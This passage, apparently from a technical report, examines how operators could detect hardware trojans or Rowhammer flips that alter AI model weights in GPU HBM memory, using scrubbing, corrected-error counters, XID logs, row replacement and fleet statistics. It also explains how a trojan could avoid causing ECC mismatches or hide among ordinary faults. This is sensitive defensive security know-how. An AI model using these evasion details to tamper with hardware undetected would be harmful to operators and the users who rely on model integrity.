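Scrubbing is still worth having. It limits how long a crude change can survive in the cells, and it makes attacks that depend on accumulating flips less productive. Suppose that *r* flips an hour land at random among *N* words, and that the scrubber visits each word every *T* hours. In each interval about (*rT*)²/2*N* words receive two flips, so the number of double flips per hour is about

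*r*²*T*/2*N*.

Halving the scrubbing interval halves the number of double flips. If the 14,311 flips per bank that Lin and colleagues caused on the A6000 were spread evenly over a day, a bank would have about 12 double flips with daily scrubbing and about 0.5 with hourly scrubbing. A shorter interval doesn't protect against miscorrection when a trojan changes all its chosen bits at once, because the flips don't need time to accumulate.

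Scrubbing can also correct a single altered bit in a weight before anyone uses it, or report damage that it can't repair. How much this helps depends on how often the accelerator reads the weight. A language model that uses all its weights for every token reads each one many times a minute, so the memory controller will usually check an altered weight long before a daily scrub reaches it. Scrubbing matters more for a mixture-of-experts model, where some groups of weights may go unread for hours, and for a spare model held in memory in case demand surges.

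A controller could scrub the memory often without using much bandwidth. Reading a 140 GB model once an hour takes about 39 MB per second, a tiny fraction of what one HBM4 stack can deliver.

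## Corrected-error logs as evidence of tampering

Errors that the hardware finds, whether on ordinary reads or while scrubbing, can leave records for an operator to check. For those records to reveal a trojan, five things must happen:

1. The tampering causes a mismatch between data and check bits.
2. The hardware counts or logs the mismatch.
3. The record reaches someone through parts that the trojan doesn't control.
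4. Someone can distinguish it from the records of ordinary faults.
5. Someone investigates before the evidence disappears.

A trojan causes no mismatch if it acts after the controller's check or supplies matching check bits. Corrected-error logs can help only against other trojans, such as those that make crude changes, those whose designer misjudged the controller's error-correcting code, and those whose changes the decoder miscorrects.

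The number of mismatches varies widely. If a trojan alters one stored bit, and neither the on-die code nor a scrubber repairs it, the controller corrects it at every read. If the model reads all its weights 20 times a second, that bit would cause 1,200 corrected errors a minute. A read-time trojan with a narrow trigger might cause one a month.

### Counters, XIDs and replaced rows

Operators of NVIDIA GPUs have three main sources of information about memory errors. A utility called nvidia-smi displays running totals of corrected and uncorrectable errors. The driver writes numbered messages, called XIDs, to the system log. The GPU also lists the memory rows due for replacement by spares, in a small permanent store called the InfoROM. NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* gives the XIDs that concern memory:

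| XID | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 48 | an uncorrectable error occurred; XID 171 places it in DRAM, XID 172 in on-chip memory |
| 94 | the GPU contained the error, so only the affected program had to stop |
| 95 | the GPU failed to contain the error |
| 63 | the GPU recorded a row for replacement |
| 64 | the GPU failed to record a row for replacement |
| 160 | the GPU marked memory for repair |

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) explains that individual single-bit errors produce no log entry because the hardware corrects them automatically. They only raise the running total of corrected errors, so an operator who keeps the system log but not the totals has no record of them.

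Row replacement leaves a more lasting trace. According to NVIDIA (2023), a GPU can replace up to eight rows per bank after uncorrectable errors, and up to 512 in all. A replacement takes effect at the next reset and lasts for the life of the GPU. The operator can see how many rows the GPU has listed for replacement, whether a replacement is pending or has failed, and how many banks still have spares. In one of NVIDIA's examples, 635 of 640 banks have all eight spares left, three have seven and two have one. These statistics don't show which two banks are down to one spare, so the operator can't tell from them whether those banks held weights.

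A server's management controller can read the same statistics without going through the operating system. This helps if someone has compromised the host computer, but the figures still come from the GPU.

NVIDIA's overview of memory-error features does not cover correctable HBM errors, so it does not specify whether the corrected total includes repairs that an HBM3 die makes internally and reports through its severity signals. If the total excludes them, the on-die code could repair a trojan's changes for years without the operator seeing the total increase.

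Other vendors report errors differently. According to the driver patch quoted by Phoronix, AMD's MI300 reports corrected errors in batches, using a threshold that the user can set, and a high threshold would hide a small number of mismatches. Huawei's *HBM Bit ECC Fault* shows a log from an Ascend accelerator that gives the bank, row and column of a multi-bit error. A decoder has to locate a wrong bit to correct it, so NVIDIA's GPUs could in principle report the addresses of corrected errors too.

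### Error counts during a real attack

Lin and colleagues used Rowhammer to flip bits in an A6000's memory with error correction on. The driver logged the location of uncorrectable errors to the nearest byte, but the card gave no bit locations for the errors it corrected. To find a flipped bit, the team inverted one bit at a time and hammered again to see whether the error returned. This lengthened the work from about a day per bank to a day and a half. An operator who suspects a trojan can't use this method without knowing what triggers the trojan.

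The total of corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stopped rising. At 1,200 errors a minute, a single altered bit would bring the total to that point within minutes, and so could a worn memory cell storing a heavily used weight. After that, a trojan elsewhere on the card could cause many more corrected errors with little effect on the total. An operator would have to record the total frequently, starting before any fault or tampering. A query takes 178 milliseconds, so checking once a second is feasible.

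The one silent corruption in the experiment, a false repair after three bit flips, raised the corrected-error total by one, just as a harmless repair would have. Lin and colleagues recommend watching for sudden rises in corrected errors and row replacements, but they warn that silent corruption doesn't trigger a replacement.

They also state that only uncorrectable errors trigger a row replacement. Cui and colleagues describe a broader rule for the A100 and H100, in which two single-bit errors at the same address count as uncorrectable and cause the GPU to replace the row. NVIDIA's count of replaced rows also includes those replaced because of correctable errors. The rules may differ between workstation and server GPUs.

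Under the broader rule, a single altered bit that stayed in the cells would trigger a replacement at its second faulty read and leave XID 63 in the log. However, the tampering would look like the most common ordinary fault. Repeated single-bit errors made up 33 of the 34 uncorrectable memory errors that Cui and colleagues counted on A100s.

### Missing and faulty records

Even records that a trojan in the memory can't reach, such as the controller's error count, can be wrong for reasons other than tampering. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* (2025) describes GPUs that reported 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 corrected errors in their on-chip memory. That number is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the largest value a 64-bit counter can hold and the result of subtracting one from zero in such a counter. Dell's fix was a driver update. That count is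 obviously wrong, but a bug that reported 12 errors instead of none would be much harder to spot.

Records of corrected errors can also be lost. *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied HBM2 errors in nineteen data centres, where each server's management controller kept two logs. One gave the number of corrected errors at each address but not when they happened. The other gave the time and address of each error, but the controller had little storage and engineers collected the logs once a day, so new entries could overwrite old ones before collection. An operator trying to link a corrected error to a particular request would need the second log, and the relevant entry may be missing.

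Some faults instead fill the log with repeated messages. In May 2022, an uncontained memory error on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, persisted for 17 days and generated more than a million duplicate entries. To avoid counting the same fault many times, Cui and colleagues merged identical messages from the same GPU if they arrived within five seconds of each other. This suits a reliability study, but an investigator looking for tampering should keep the original messages, because merging removes timing information that might connect errors to a request.

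### How often ordinary memory fails

The data-centre study shows roughly how many corrected errors arise without tampering. Wu and colleagues studied more than 60,000 HBM2 stacks on about 15,000 accelerators for 27 months and recorded 466 million corrected errors. All of them came from 808 stacks, fewer than 1.4 per cent of the total. They occurred in only 10,817 cells, an average of about 43,000 errors per cell.

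Ko and colleagues convert these results to 35 errors per die per month, about 500 times the rate in a study of DDR4 memory at ByteDance, but caution that the platforms and workloads differ. The average is also typical of very few dies, because more than 98 per cent of stacks had no corrected errors and a few cells had a huge number of them. A fleet-wide total therefore mostly reflects how often programs read a few bad cells. The number of stacks with any errors is more useful, and in this fleet it grew by about one a day.

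Unlike HBM2, HBM3 has on-die error correction, so it should expose fewer errors. But Kim and colleagues cite a report of many error interrupts from HBM3 devices and infer that the errors arose outside what the on-die code covers.

An uncorrectable error without earlier warnings does not suggest tampering either. Wu and colleagues found no clear correlation between the rate of corrected errors and the uncorrectable errors that required action. *Cordial*, by Gu, Gu and colleagues, examined more than 80,000 HBM stacks used to train large AI models. Of the rows with an uncorrectable error requiring action, 95.6 per cent had shown no earlier error of any kind.

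For NVIDIA GPUs, Cui and colleagues provide figures from Delta, and Ko and colleagues cite Meta's report on training Llama 3. Uncorrectable HBM3 errors interrupted that training run 72 times in 54 days, or once every 18 hours on average. The last column of the table is GPU-hours divided by errors.

| GPUs | GPU-hours | Uncorrectable HBM errors | GPU-hours per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, 448 A100s | 9.6 million | 34 | 280,000 |
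| Delta, 608 H100s | 2.1 million | 24 | 89,000 |
| Meta, 16,384 H100s | 21.2 million | 72 (job interruptions only) | 295,000 |

The error rates of the two H100 fleets differ by a factor of more than three. Delta's count includes repeated single-bit errors, while Meta's includes only errors that interrupted the job, and 24 errors is a small sample. An operator whose error rate was three times Meta's would therefore have little reason to suspect a trojan.

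*Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) compares error rates on three supercomputers, using logs that cover 10,693 A100 GPUs and 67.77 million GPU-hours.

### The share of alarms that would be false

Suppose an operator treats every uncorrectable HBM error as a possible sign of tampering. The following calculation uses one measured rate and two invented figures:

- **Measured:** a fleet of 16,384 GPUs has accidental errors at the rate Meta reported, which gives 72 × 365 / 54, or about 487 alarms a year.
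- **Invented:** there is a 1 per cent chance that one GPU in the fleet contains a trojan that alters weights.
- **Invented:** the trojan, if present, causes one alarm a year.

We expect 0.01 genuine alarms a year and 487 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is genuine is about 1 in 49,000. If an engineer spent two days on each alarm, a year's false alarms would take more than four working years. The table shows how these results change with the two invented figures.

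| Chance of a trojan in the fleet | Alarms it would cause each year | Chance that a given alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 in 49,000 |
| 1% | 100 | about 1 in 490 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 in 488 |
| 100% | 100 | about 1 in 6 |

In the last case, all 100 genuine alarms would come from one GPU, while an average sound GPU would cause 0.03 alarms a year. The operator would certainly notice that GPU, but would probably conclude that it was defective and replace it. This would remove the trojan from the fleet without anyone learning that it had existed. Any other GPUs from the same source with the same trojan would stay in service.

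Using corrected errors as the alarm doesn't avoid the problem. In the study by Wu and colleagues, about 5 per cent of accelerators had at least one corrected error in 27 months. At that rate, nearly 400 GPUs in the example fleet would have their first corrected error each year. On-die correction in newer memory would lower that number, but it would also hide some tampering.

Any further evidence has to overcome these odds. The calculation is

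odds of tampering after the evidence = odds before × *P*(evidence if tampering) / *P*(evidence if ordinary fault).

An error count alone often has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a trojan and a worn memory cell can produce the same count. To raise the odds of tampering from 1 to 49,000 to even, an operator needs evidence that is 49,000 times as likely under tampering as under an ordinary fault.

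### Patterns that would mean more than totals

A trojan that targets weights would cause errors in the part of memory that holds them. If weights fill 60 per cent of a GPU's memory, an accidental error at a random location has a 60 per cent chance of landing there, so a single error in the weights raises the odds of tampering by a factor of at most 1.7. Twenty independent errors, all in the weights, would raise the odds by a factor of up to 27,000.

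Accidental errors are rarely that independent. Gu and colleagues found that in 78 per cent of banks with uncorrectable errors that required action, the errors formed one or two clusters of rows. Twenty errors in one bad region therefore provide little more evidence than a single error. An accelerator also reads weights constantly, so errors discovered on reads will tend to be in the weights even without tampering. The test also needs the errors' addresses, which NVIDIA's totals of corrected errors don't include.

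The operator can better distinguish a trojan from a worn memory cell by reloading the model at different physical addresses. A worn cell causes errors at the same address each time, so errors that follow a particular weight to its new address are unlikely to come from one. A trojan could also target a fixed physical address, so errors that don't move don't rule one out.

Accidental faults, as well as tampering, can cause errors that occur with only one model. Wu and colleagues point out that a cell stuck at 1 causes no error while the correct value is also 1. For a randomly chosen bit, the fault would cause errors with about half of all models. The operator can check for a stuck cell by writing a test pattern to the memory and then its inverse, because one of the two will expose it. Errors that appear with the model but with neither pattern need another explanation. That could still be an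 accidental fault, since some cells fail only when their neighbours hold certain values.

Corrected errors that depend on the prompt would be stronger evidence of tampering. A language model that uses all its weights for every token reads a bad memory cell every time, so the resulting errors should not vary with the prompt. Suppose the count of corrected errors rises by accident during one request in 1,000, and an operator notices a rise after a particular prompt. If the count rises again in each of three replays of that prompt, but not during other prompts run in between, the probability of three accidental rises is one in a billion. This would easily outweigh prior odds of 1 in 49,000.

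The test is weaker for a mixture-of-experts model, because the prompt affects which weights the accelerator reads. A worn memory cell that stores part of a rarely used group of weights could cause errors on only a few prompts. The operator would have to check whether other prompts that use the same group also cause errors.

The same error location on many devices could indicate a trojan copied into every chip. A 16-gigabyte stack contains about 537 million 32-byte words, so two independent, random faults in two stacks would affect the same word only about once in 537 million cases. But chips of the same design share weaknesses. Wu and colleagues found that columns 7, 15, 23 and 31 of a bank had, on average, more than four times as many errors as other columns, and suspect interference between neighbouring signals. Dies in the lower half of the stack also failed more often, perhaps because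 they shed heat less well.

Errors in the same column on many devices are weak evidence of tampering. Errors at the same bank, row, column and bit would be much stronger evidence, although a flaw in the mask used to print the chips could also cause them. Huawei's log format gives enough detail to compare banks, rows and columns across devices. Operators of NVIDIA GPUs would have to rely mainly on uncorrectable errors.

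Comparing manufacturing lots can reveal effects too small to see on one GPU. At Meta's rate, a lot of 1,000 H100s would have about 30 uncorrectable errors a year, with chance variation normally between about 19 and 41. If one lot had 60, the difference would be clear even though only about one GPU in 33 had caused an extra error. The usual explanation would be poor manufacturing, since defects also cluster by lot. That explanation would be much weaker if the extra errors also depended on one model or prompt.

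### Repairs that remove evidence

The usual response to a memory error can make tampering harder to prove. After an uncorrectable error on an A100 or H100, the driver ends the affected program and marks the memory page as unusable. NVIDIA states that the GPU will not map that page for any current or new program, so the operator can't use ordinary software to read the altered weights and compare them with the master copy. At the next reset, the GPU replaces the affected row with a spare and makes the page available again.

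The list of replaced rows isn't entirely permanent either. If a bank runs out of spares, the GPU can reassign a spare from a row with correctable errors to a row with an uncorrectable error. An investigator who looked only at the latest list could miss the earlier correctable errors.

Replacing a faulty row may not stop errors caused by a trojan that sits outside the cell array and responds to an address, because the spare row takes over that address. NVIDIA's GPUs raise a failure flag when an uncorrectable error requires them to replace a row they have already replaced. A faulty driver shared by several rows could also raise this flag, so it doesn't prove tampering, but such a GPU deserves a closer look than one with a single bad row.

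Operators usually have good reasons to act quickly. Recovering from one double-bit error kept a node on Delta out of service for 19 hours. Delta's engineers watch for uncorrectable errors to replace faulty GPUs promptly, and Cui and colleagues believe the engineers replaced most of the GPUs that failed during early testing. Once a GPU goes back under warranty, the operator has only the saved logs, and the hardware is with a company whose supply chain may need investigating.

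A cheap precaution before every reset is to record the original XID messages, the history of corrected errors, the row statistics, the model in use and the addresses where its weights were loaded. Keeping a few failed GPUs from each lot would cost more but leave hardware to examine if a pattern emerged later.

### When a repair looked like a compromise

In one documented case, a memory repair set off a security check. When an HBM3 channel fails on some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently switch off the channel by programming fuses in the chip. This lets the GPU keep working, but it also changes the hardware measurements that the GPU provides for attestation.

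Older drivers did not recognise the new measurements as legitimate, so attestation failed with mismatch messages that would have looked to an operator like signs of altered hardware. In an advisory, NVIDIA said the failures did not indicate a security vulnerability, recommended driver version 550.127.05 or later, and suggested that operators cite the advisory when discussing the failures with their security teams.

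Attestation correctly detected a change in the hardware, but the older drivers could not recognise an authorised repair. The advisory also created a small risk of the opposite mistake, because an operator could use it to dismiss a failure on a GPU that had never had a channel repaired. Operators can reduce this risk by checking whether the GPU's repair history accounts for the mismatch.

NVIDIA could fix the false alarms because a repaired GPU has predictable measurements, which a newer driver can accept. Corrected errors have no expected total to compare against, because an untampered GPU may report none in two years or tens of thousands from one cell.
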